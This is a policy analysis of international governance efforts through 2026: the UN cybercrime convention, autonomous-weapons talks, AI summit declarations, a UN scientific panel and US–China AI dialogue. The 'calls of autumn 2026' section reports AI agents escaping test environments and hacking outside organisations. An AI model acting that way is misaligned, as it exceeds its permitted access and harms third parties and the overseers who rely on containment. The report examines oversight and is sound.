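The UN's earlier crime treaties also leave review to their members, and governments regard police cooperation as their own business. To detect abuse, a monitor would need to see individual requests, many of which are confidential. Members don't have to publish how many requests they make or refuse. Under Article 55, they need only consider sharing statistics on cybercrime.

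One member can take a dispute with another to arbitration and then to the International Court of Justice, but members may opt out. All three countries that have ratified the convention so far (Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam) have opted out.

Outside observers could partly make up for the lack of a monitor by reporting abuses. When delegates met in Vienna in January 2026 to write the conference's rules, they couldn't agree on how much access to give observers. Ian Tennant, of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, reports that the EU, Japan and some Latin American countries wanted broad access, while Russia, Iran, North Korea and the African Group wanted stricter vetting. Some governments also wanted to limit what observers could say, particularly in criticism of governments. The African Group rejected the chair's final compromise.

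Observers' experience in the negotiations may have hardened positions. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo describe the talks as unusually open, with rights groups and companies lobbying delegates in the corridors and addressing some sessions. Tennant blames the failing review of the organised crime convention on the exclusion of such groups. Money is also so short that Vietnam had to pay for some of the interpreting in Vienna.

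### Slow ratification and a disputed protocol

The number of signatories has grown faster than the number of parties. The UN Treaty Collection's *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité* listed 79 signatories in July 2026. Indonesia and India signed in September, and by early November the total was 95, according to Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026). *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) put the total at 96 on 4 December, including Britain, Canada, Australia and two-thirds of EU members.

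Only three countries had ratified the convention in Propp's count, and it takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratifies. Kazakhstan was not yet among the three, but its parliament has approved ratification, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan to join international cooperation in combating cybercrime*. Countries can sign until 31 December 2026, and those that have not signed by then can still join by accession.

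Russia is already trying to expand the treaty. The General Assembly told the negotiating committee to draft a supplementary protocol that could add crimes, and the committee will meet in Vienna from 18 to 29 January 2027. According to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026), Russia's proposal includes extremism, public disorder, offences involving historical content and the criminal use of AI. It would also preserve criminal penalties for other deliberate unlawful acts that use digital systems and cause substantial harm. China wants to outlaw intentionally spreading false information with AI.

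Anjum and Abdalla reply that the convention already applies to its listed crimes, such as fraud, when someone commits them with AI. Switzerland made a similar argument about the UN norms. A general ban on AI-generated falsehoods would go further by letting governments punish people for what they publish even if nobody was defrauded. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want proof of a gap in existing law before adding offences. The United States calls the talks premature, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*, while Brazil, Nigeria and Ecuador support a protocol with limited scope.

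The committee can draft a protocol in January, but the conference can't consider adopting one until the convention has at least 60 parties. If consensus fails, adoption will require a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. The protocol will bind only countries that choose to join it. Russia therefore can't impose its list of crimes on democracies this way, though it could create a smaller group of states that help each other prosecute speech.

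## Talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Someone still has to activate it and may tell it what kinds of target to look for, but may not know exactly what it will hit or when, as Anews explains. With a remotely piloted drone, an operator decides whether to fire. Drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, according to UN figures in Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026), a story by the American broadcaster NPR. Because most drone strikes still happen under some human control, a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have prevented few of these deaths.

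Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. Russia and the United States both oppose binding rules, and the states pressing hardest for them are mostly small and medium powers. The split was different in the cybercrime talks, where Russia wanted a new treaty and most Western governments did not.

### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which states adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its rules are in separate protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the parties that accept it. The convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, Israel and India, and they decide by consensus. The consensus rule keeps the main developers of autonomous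 weapons in the talks, because the others can't outvote them, but it also lets any one of those developers block an agreement.

Three informal meetings of experts, from 2014 to 2016, led to a formal expert group. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a treaty. Future of Life Institute's *Handful of countries including the US and Russia hamper discussions* (2018) reports that Russia, Israel, Australia, South Korea and the United States refused, and that Russia alone got the next year's talks cut from ten days to seven. In 2021 Russia and other opponents stopped the experts from submitting a report on their work, according to Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. In 2023 the parties gave the group until 2026 to write "elements of an instrument", leaving open whether it would be legally binding.

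*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes growing support for rules in two tiers. The first tier would ban weapons that nobody could use in line with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. The second would limit how armies use all other autonomous weapons. Using a weapon in the first tier is already illegal, so the ban adds little unless it names particular kinds of weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants it to name weapons with unpredictable effects and weapons that target people. In a working paper (ICRC, 2026), it also proposes that other autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature. That would allow an attack on a tank but not on a house that soldiers are using.

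### What the experts agreed in 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. For the first time, the report contained an agreed description of the weapons under discussion. Under it, a lethal autonomous weapon system is one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. According to a machine-generated UN transcript, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, stated for the record that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He also said that a weapon falls under the description if officers give it a category of target, such as tanks, and it picks which ones to hit, but not if they order an attack on a particular formation they have identified themselves, because they have then chosen the targets.

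The report also states that using these weapons requires human control and judgement, and that people can't pass their legal responsibility to a machine. It includes measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life.

The text lost several stronger passages in the last days of the talks. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening it. The final version dropped ethical considerations, any mention of design and development, and the words "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability". An earlier draft, the expert group's *Rolling text* (2025), had prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack nobody could anticipate and limit. The Red Cross said this prohibition had broad support but was removed.

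### Why states disagree about a treaty

Delegates discussed the report at a preparatory meeting a week later, according to another machine-generated transcript, the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. It argued that existing law fully applies, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should decide for itself how people control them. The United States wanted several more years to work out how existing law applies, along with voluntary exchanges about military practice. In October it proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding text.

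American officials have long argued that autonomous weapons may be more precise. A machine may well aim better than a frightened soldier, which is a good reason not to ban all autonomous weapons. It is a weaker reason to reject two-tier rules, because they would leave accurate and predictable weapons legal.

India warned against stigmatising new technology or hindering legitimate research, and said that states face different security conditions. It wants discussions to continue under the convention and opposes parallel rules elsewhere. Israel supports further talks but stressed that the report does not settle what kind of instrument should follow. Bruun and colleagues report that both countries had reservations about the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", partly because it might apply to a weapon's design as well as its use.

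Supporters of a treaty make legal and moral arguments. Austria fears that without one, each country will interpret the law in its own way. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, told NPR that letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions crosses a moral line, and that better technology would not change this. Her argument would apply even to a weapon that made fewer mistakes than a soldier.

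Singapore also hopes for binding rules but doubts that a treaty would be effective without the states that have the most advanced weapons. This is probably the best practical argument for patience, but it also gives those states a reason to keep refusing, since their refusal would justify delay.

### China's narrow definition

China has called for a ban since 2018, which makes it sound closer to Austria than to Russia. But it has defined the weapons it would ban so narrowly that few, if any, armies would want them. In papers submitted in 2018 and 2022, China listed five basic characteristics:

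- The weapon is lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions or targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

A drone might circle over a battlefield for two hours, find vehicles by itself and destroy them. It would lack the third characteristic if it had a working off switch, the fourth if it distinguished tanks from buses, and the fifth if its software stayed fixed during the mission. Such a drone would therefore not count as unacceptable under China's papers, although it matches the experts' description exactly. A weapon with the fourth characteristic would already be illegal under the rule against indiscriminate attacks. In 2018 China also proposed to ban only the use of such weapons, which would have let it keep developing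 them.

States could still widen a narrow ban later, and it would at least rule out weapons that nobody can switch off. China accepted the experts' broader description in September, but this doesn't commit it to anything. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at the French Institute of International Relations, calls the Chinese position calculated ambiguity in Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. China says it supports a legally binding instrument once conditions are ripe. It risks little by taking this position while Russia and the United States block the talks.

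### The review conference of November 2026

The parties met from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit machines killing without human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal sessions all week. It also kept out observers, including the EU, so the others negotiated informally (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). Russia's tactics were partly about the war in Ukraine. Excélsior had reported before the meeting that Russia was using procedure to stop the EU from denouncing the war at the talks. The United States repeated its proposal for five years of work on voluntary guidelines. Two EU diplomats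 said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel also resisted binding rules.

The parties reached a compromise at about 4:30 a.m. on 21 November. The expert group will "elaborate" an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to these weapons. It will report in 2028, when it should also recommend the instrument's legal form. Some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A Brazilian diplomat said that countries that wanted a treaty gave way in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

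The new mandate is a small advance on the previous one, since the group will now work on an instrument instead of its elements. Its two-year term is also much closer to the one year the Red Cross wanted than to the five the United States wanted. But the consensus rule still applies, so Russia or any other party can block a binding protocol in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

### The vote in New York

On 29 October, three weeks before the conference, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The committee decides by majority, and 163 states voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

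The vote overstates support for a treaty, because a state can support negotiating an instrument, as the resolution proposed, without wanting it to be binding. Around 100 states at the conference backed binding rules, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counts 130 supporters worldwide, some of which are not parties to the convention. Even 100 is a large majority, though, so the seven states would probably have got their negotiations under a majority rule.

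Differences in political values do not explain the vote well. The five opponents were two democracies and three authoritarian states, and the United States and Russia were on the same side even though Russia was fighting a country that the United States had armed. The main opponents share an interest in building these weapons. In October, for example, the Pentagon set up a command for autonomous warfare. Ukraine is a partial exception, because its army depends on drones, yet it was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). However, Ukraine risked little by taking this position if it expected Russia to block the protocol.

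Supporters could take the matter to the General Assembly or negotiate outside the UN, as states did with the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel never joined either ban. Since 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the mine ban because they see a greater danger of a Russian attack, with no obvious change in their values.

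### Why inspectors can't see autonomy

A small drone might carry a camera, an explosive charge and a chip that recognises vehicles. In supervised mode, the software marks a vehicle on the operator's screen and waits for approval to attack. In autonomous mode, the drone attacks without waiting. The two modes may differ by a few lines of code, which an army can change the night after an inspection.

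A drone's operating mode is harder to verify than a nuclear missile's type because it leaves no comparable physical trace. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under the INF Treaty distinguished the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from the outside, by measuring the neutrons that their different warheads gave off.

Inspectors could ask to read the software instead. They would have to confirm that the code they read was the code on every drone, and that nobody would replace it later. They would also learn how the drone recognises targets, which could help an enemy deceive it. Türkiye, a major drone exporter, said in September that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data.

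The experts' capability test avoids part of this difficulty. An inspector has to determine only whether the drone could attack by itself, not whether it will. But a great many military drones could do so after a software update. A ban on the capability would therefore cover weapons that armies use only under supervision, while a rule on use would require evidence from the battlefield.

National technical means don't reliably show whether a person is controlling a weapon. Another state might suspect that a drone is autonomous if it detects no radio link to an operator, but in Ukraine both armies steer some drones through long fibre-optic cables, which give off no radio signal. An active link doesn't prove human control either, because the operator may only be watching.

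### Keeping records of each strike

If inspectors can't check the weapon beforehand, they might check a record of the strike afterwards. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a version of this in 2013. For every strike, the army would store what the operator saw and the command the operator gave. It would keep the record secret but register a hash, a short code computed from the record. Any change to the record would change the hash. If another state later questioned the strike, the army could show the record to investigators, who would recompute the hash and see whether it matched the registered one.

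This protects military secrets fairly well, because most records would stay with the army. But a matching hash proves only that nobody has changed the file since registering it. An army could record a false approval at the time of the strike or leave out some strikes. Many attack drones destroy themselves on impact, so the record would have to come from the operator's equipment, and a jammed drone may be unable to send its part of the record. Even an honest record can't show how carefully the operator thought. An operator who approves every target within two seconds looks the same in the log as one who checks each target, unless investigators also study the timing.

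A further problem with after-the-fact investigation is that the suspected state would investigate itself under the 2025 draft, which asked states to set up effective internal mechanisms to investigate incidents that might have broken the law. By contrast, the OPCW can send its own teams to suspected chemical attacks. Sarin also leaves residues that a laboratory can identify, while the fragments of a drone may show what it could do but not who chose the target.

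Investigators may be unable to establish whether a weapon attacked without an operator's control, as a case from Libya shows. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters the year before, and that the drones were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator. The report did not show whether any particular strike had happened that way, and the manufacturer said that an operator had to approve each attack.

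Better records would have helped there. In September, the experts removed from their text the principle of traceability, which could have been the basis for a duty to keep such records. Mexico, Ireland and Norway all regretted its removal.

Weak verification is probably not the main reason the talks have stalled. Russia, the United States, India and Israel did not mention it when they commented on the experts' report in September. The convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspections, yet the major military powers accepted it, presumably because such lasers mattered little to them. Autonomous weapons matter much more, so a state that gave them up would have more to fear if a rival secretly cheated. Verification could therefore become the main obstacle if the opponents became willing to accept limits.

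### Voluntary alternatives

The United States has preferred voluntary commitments that cover all military uses of AI. In February 2023 it announced the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it promise to review new weapons for legality, train the people who use them, test systems throughout their lives and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but China, Russia and India had not.

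The declaration gives governments a shared list of good practices and doesn't require them to prove they follow them. That makes it easy to join, but most of the states that have joined are American allies and partners, which were already unlikely to fight one another.

A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in the Netherlands with a wider group. The Netherlands did not invite Russia. The United States and China both endorsed the first text, but support has since shrunk.

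| REAIM summit | States endorsing the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

Israel attended the first summit but did not endorse its text. The Seoul text was more specific than the first and called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine were among those that signed in A Coruña.

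The two largest military powers have therefore declined to endorse a document that had no legal force and no inspections, so fear of being bound or watched can't fully explain their refusal. But American officials said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, so the two countries have not rejected every commitment on the subject.

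## Summit declarations and UN bodies on AI

Governments have held a separate series of summits on AI since 2023, and at first the hosts concentrated on frontier AI. All the declarations are voluntary. The summit texts cover only civilian uses, according to a note in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Since the first summit, the number of signatories has roughly tripled and the promises have become vaguer.

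### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the first declaration on 1 November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The signatories included the United States, China, India, Saudi Arabia and Israel. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Summit*, they agreed to identify risks of shared concern, study them together and develop domestic policies, which could differ between countries. No government promised to limit or inspect any model, so there was little to verify. A smaller group of governments, without China, separately agreed with leading companies to test new models before release.

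The meeting led Britain and the United States to set up AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models. The participants also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a research review led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

China attended the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign its ministerial statement. The 27 countries and the EU that did sign agreed to work before the next summit on shared thresholds, meaning the levels of capability above which a model would pose a severe risk without safeguards. One example is the ability to give real help to someone making a biological weapon. The governments had announced no shared thresholds by the time they met in Paris nine months later.

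Companies made firmer promises in Seoul. Sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, each promised to publish a policy by the Paris summit explaining which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below an intolerable level. Anyone could check the first promise on the companies' websites. Four more companies had joined by early 2025, and about twelve of the twenty had published a policy.

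The promise not to deploy is much harder to check, because each company sets its own limit and judges whether it has crossed it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before publishing full details of the safety tests. Google said it had kept its promises, and no official body had the job of deciding who was right.

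By the Paris summit of February 2025, the hosts' focus had moved from safety to adoption, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*. Organisations working on safety and security threats had to present their work in hotels around the city, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the final statement (The Brussels Times, *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI*, 2025). The statement deals mainly with access to AI, jobs and energy use. Knott notes in *Paris AI Summit summary* that it says nothing concrete about AI risks and doesn't mention the safety report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley.

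The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris AI summit agreement, for nearly opposite reasons. Britain found the text too vague on global governance and thought it failed to address national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. JD Vance, the US vice-president, warned that too much regulation could hold the industry back.

The United States and China both signed the declaration from the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*. The Indian hosts had delayed the text by a day to collect more signatures. The declaration's main proposals, described in Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems*, include a shared collection of testing tools and a charter on access to AI resources,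 both voluntary. The day before, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, had said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He could still accept the declaration because it doesn't require signatories to do anything.

| Summit | Countries signing | United States | China | Example of what they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | Joint study of frontier risks |
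| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | 27 | Yes | No | Work on shared risk thresholds |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 | No | Yes | An observatory on AI's energy use |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 86 | Yes | Yes | A voluntary collection of testing tools |

None of the four texts gives anyone the job of checking whether governments keep their word.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create two bodies on non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gathers existing research into an annual report, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, all 193 member states can discuss policy with companies and researchers (Fudan University, 2026).

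The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. The UN General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. China, Russia and many American allies voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. The panel can't impose rules, but American officials may reasonably expect an official account of the dangers to strengthen demands for them.

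Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, the panel's co-chairs, presented its preliminary report in July 2026. The panel warned of harm to users' mental health, destructive uses of AI and difficulty in controlling it, according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. It also found that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities (IISD, 2026). By late November the panel had also published a thematic paper and met a second time.

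The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and the next is due in New York in May 2027. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a debate on AI, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. For countries without AI companies or testing institutes, the panel's report may be the best independent evidence available. But the panel relies on what others have published, and it has no right to enter a laboratory or demand a company's test results.

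### The calls of autumn 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI software. Anthropic and Meta revealed that their models had also hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

On 21 September, 22 political leaders issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an initiative by Finland and Norway. They want companies to accept mandatory testing of models before release. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models pass certain capability thresholds, but they did not specify which capabilities would count. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to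 the IAEA (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026).

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the call's first signatories. The signatories include the leaders of Denmark, Germany and Kazakhstan and the foreign ministers of Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. These five governments have very different political values. Most of the signatories' countries have no leading AI developer, so the proposed rules would mainly restrain companies elsewhere.

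Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, objected that a global agreement would take years. He said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing laws, with prison for executives or fines in the billions. But this would do little about developers that operate outside both jurisdictions.

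Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on 9 November that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments that signed that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. Other governments joined later, and two weeks after the meeting a UN envoy put the total at 17 states.

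In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published in full by Government.nl, the signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Companies committed to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use, but promised to support outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories also committed in general terms to information sharing, incident reporting and early warning systems. On the details, they only recognised the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help.

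The Paris Call has no deadlines, common risk limits or penalties. It commits the signatories to strict compliance with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities. This adds little, because companies already have to obey binding standards where they exist, and where a country has none, there is nothing to comply with. The Dutch and French versions list verification among the areas that need immediate results, while the Canadian version omits it from the same sentence. The text doesn't specify who would verify what.

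AI companies currently decide how much access to give outside testers, and they face a trade-off between transparency and security. Diario Huarpe's *Regulación de la IA* describes researchers who want deep access to models and companies that fear exposing vulnerabilities or sensitive data.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). Independent experts would test advanced models, and countries would report serious incidents across borders. Guterres wants countries to have national systems that work together rather than use one model for every country. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation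 (Head Topics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*).

The hosts' closing declaration was a political appeal, and Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the idea. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, raised the more practical question of whether an AI company should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados. She thinks it should. The governments that signed the Paris Call recognised the need for clear rules on such cross-border harm but did not write any.

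### American, Chinese and European programmes

The Trump administration argues that heavy regulation would slow a technology with enormous benefits, and that international bodies should not decide how Americans build it. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed exporting American chips and models to allies and resisting Chinese influence in international organisations. In New Delhi, the administration signed a separate declaration with India favouring an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). At home, it has relied heavily on companies to restrain themselves. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that Trump brought executives together in September 2026 to sign an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation. The administration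 talks to China directly about AI risks, so it objects mainly to global rule-making.

China presents AI as a public good that no country should monopolise. Its premier, Li Qiang, announced the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan treats the UN as the main channel for cooperation and calls for shared infrastructure, open-source technology, safety testing and help for developing countries. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. The programme appeals to governments that feel excluded from Western-led groups, and it suits China because American export controls have cut it off from the best chips.

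European governments generally prefer binding rules. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based. In September 2024, the Council of Europe, which also runs the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, opened the first legally binding international treaty on AI for signature. Countries that join must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. They must also assess risks, provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system violates, and set up effective domestic oversight.

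The Council of Europe convention leaves large gaps. It excludes national defence and lets members exempt national security activities. Its rules apply to public authorities and companies acting for them, but each member may choose to apply the same obligations to other companies or address their risks in another way. Members report to a conference of the parties, which has no inspectors. This flexibility helped to attract countries outside Europe.

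The United States signed the convention under Joe Biden on the day it opened, but less than six months later, under Donald Trump, it refused to sign the much weaker Paris statement. The new government's view of regulation is a better explanation for this than American political values, which can hardly have changed that quickly. China signed the Bletchley and Paris texts alongside European democracies, which is also inconsistent with a simple divide over values.

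### Whether declarations change anything

Critics think voluntary declarations let governments look active without doing much. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that the Paris Call asks for the right things but will never work without regulators to follow up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, took the US signature in New Delhi as a sign that the industry approved of the agenda. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that having any commitments matters most, and that governments should build on them toward binding ones.

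Shared definitions can be useful even when nobody enforces them. Suppose one company reports every time an agent leaves its test environment, while another reports only the cases that damage someone else's system. The first will look more dangerous even if its agents escape less often. Governments can't compare the two, or set a limit for both, until they agree on what counts as an incident. The Paris Call's plans for common incident categories and test formats address this problem.

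The record so far supports a modest version of Russell's view. The safety institutes that began at Bletchley grew into an international testing network, which the Paris signatories plan to use. The Seoul commitments probably led some companies to publish safety policies, but at most nine of the roughly twelve, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit. The governments planned to set shared thresholds but did not, and two years later leaders were again calling for an institution that would need them.

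The companies' promise to publish policies probably worked better because it had a deadline and a result that outsiders could see. The Paris Call includes a similar promise, to create a public repository of test results, but sets no deadline. Anyone will be able to check whether the repository exists by the next AI summit, due in Geneva in 2027.

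## US–China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024 the United States and China have said that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons, opened a dialogue on AI, and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. According to the United States, they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. None of these four commitments is legally binding or limits what either country may build. The two governments usually publish separate accounts of their meetings, so the points that appear in both are the best guide to what they agreed.

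### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their experts should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but made no decisions and issued no joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024).

The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) reports that the American side raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese account, which Geopolitechs translated, leaves out those concerns. It alone reports that China wanted the UN to lead on AI governance and objected to American "restrictions and pressure". Neither account lists a defence official among the participants.

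Biden and Xi went further in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese text, reprinted in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, has the same statement with "stressed" instead of "affirmed". Only the American version adds that both leaders saw a need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

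The nuclear sentence covers the decision to launch, but not the information that decision is based on. An AI system that analyses radar and satellite data might wrongly report 200 incoming missiles, leaving a president ten minutes to respond. If the president orders a launch, a human has still made the decision and the state has kept its promise. Neither country could easily prove that it was complying, because inspectors who traced how a launch order travels would also learn how to interrupt one.

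The promise was probably easy to make, since few leaders would want a machine to take this decision away from them, but Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made such a statement (The White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Biden had only two months left in office, and little further cooperation on AI followed until 2026.

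### Beijing, May 2026

Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. The American side announced it first. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, spoke of a "protocol" on AI intended mainly to keep the most capable models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. He seems to have meant a plan for talks, not a legally binding text.

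China was slower to mention the dialogue. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026) covers subjects from Taiwan to tourism but does not mention AI. Four days later, a ministry spokesperson confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold the dialogue, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. The spokesperson did not mention non-state actors.

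The two governments had a new reason to talk after the American company Anthropic restricted access in April to Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. In DigiChina's collection *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Chinese officials first suspected American hype, or a pretext for shutting China out. She says they later worried that American firms would build powerful hacking tools and deny them to China while Chinese networks remained exposed. In the same collection, Paul Triolo suggests that Washington consider giving China some protection through shared defensive work.

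### Washington, September 2026

Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade talks. China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Senior officials are therefore handling the AI talks, but they also negotiate tariffs. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had suggested in May that the talks might go better if the two sides discussed chip exports separately.

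Trump then lowered expectations. On the day of the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). At the White House, Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control".

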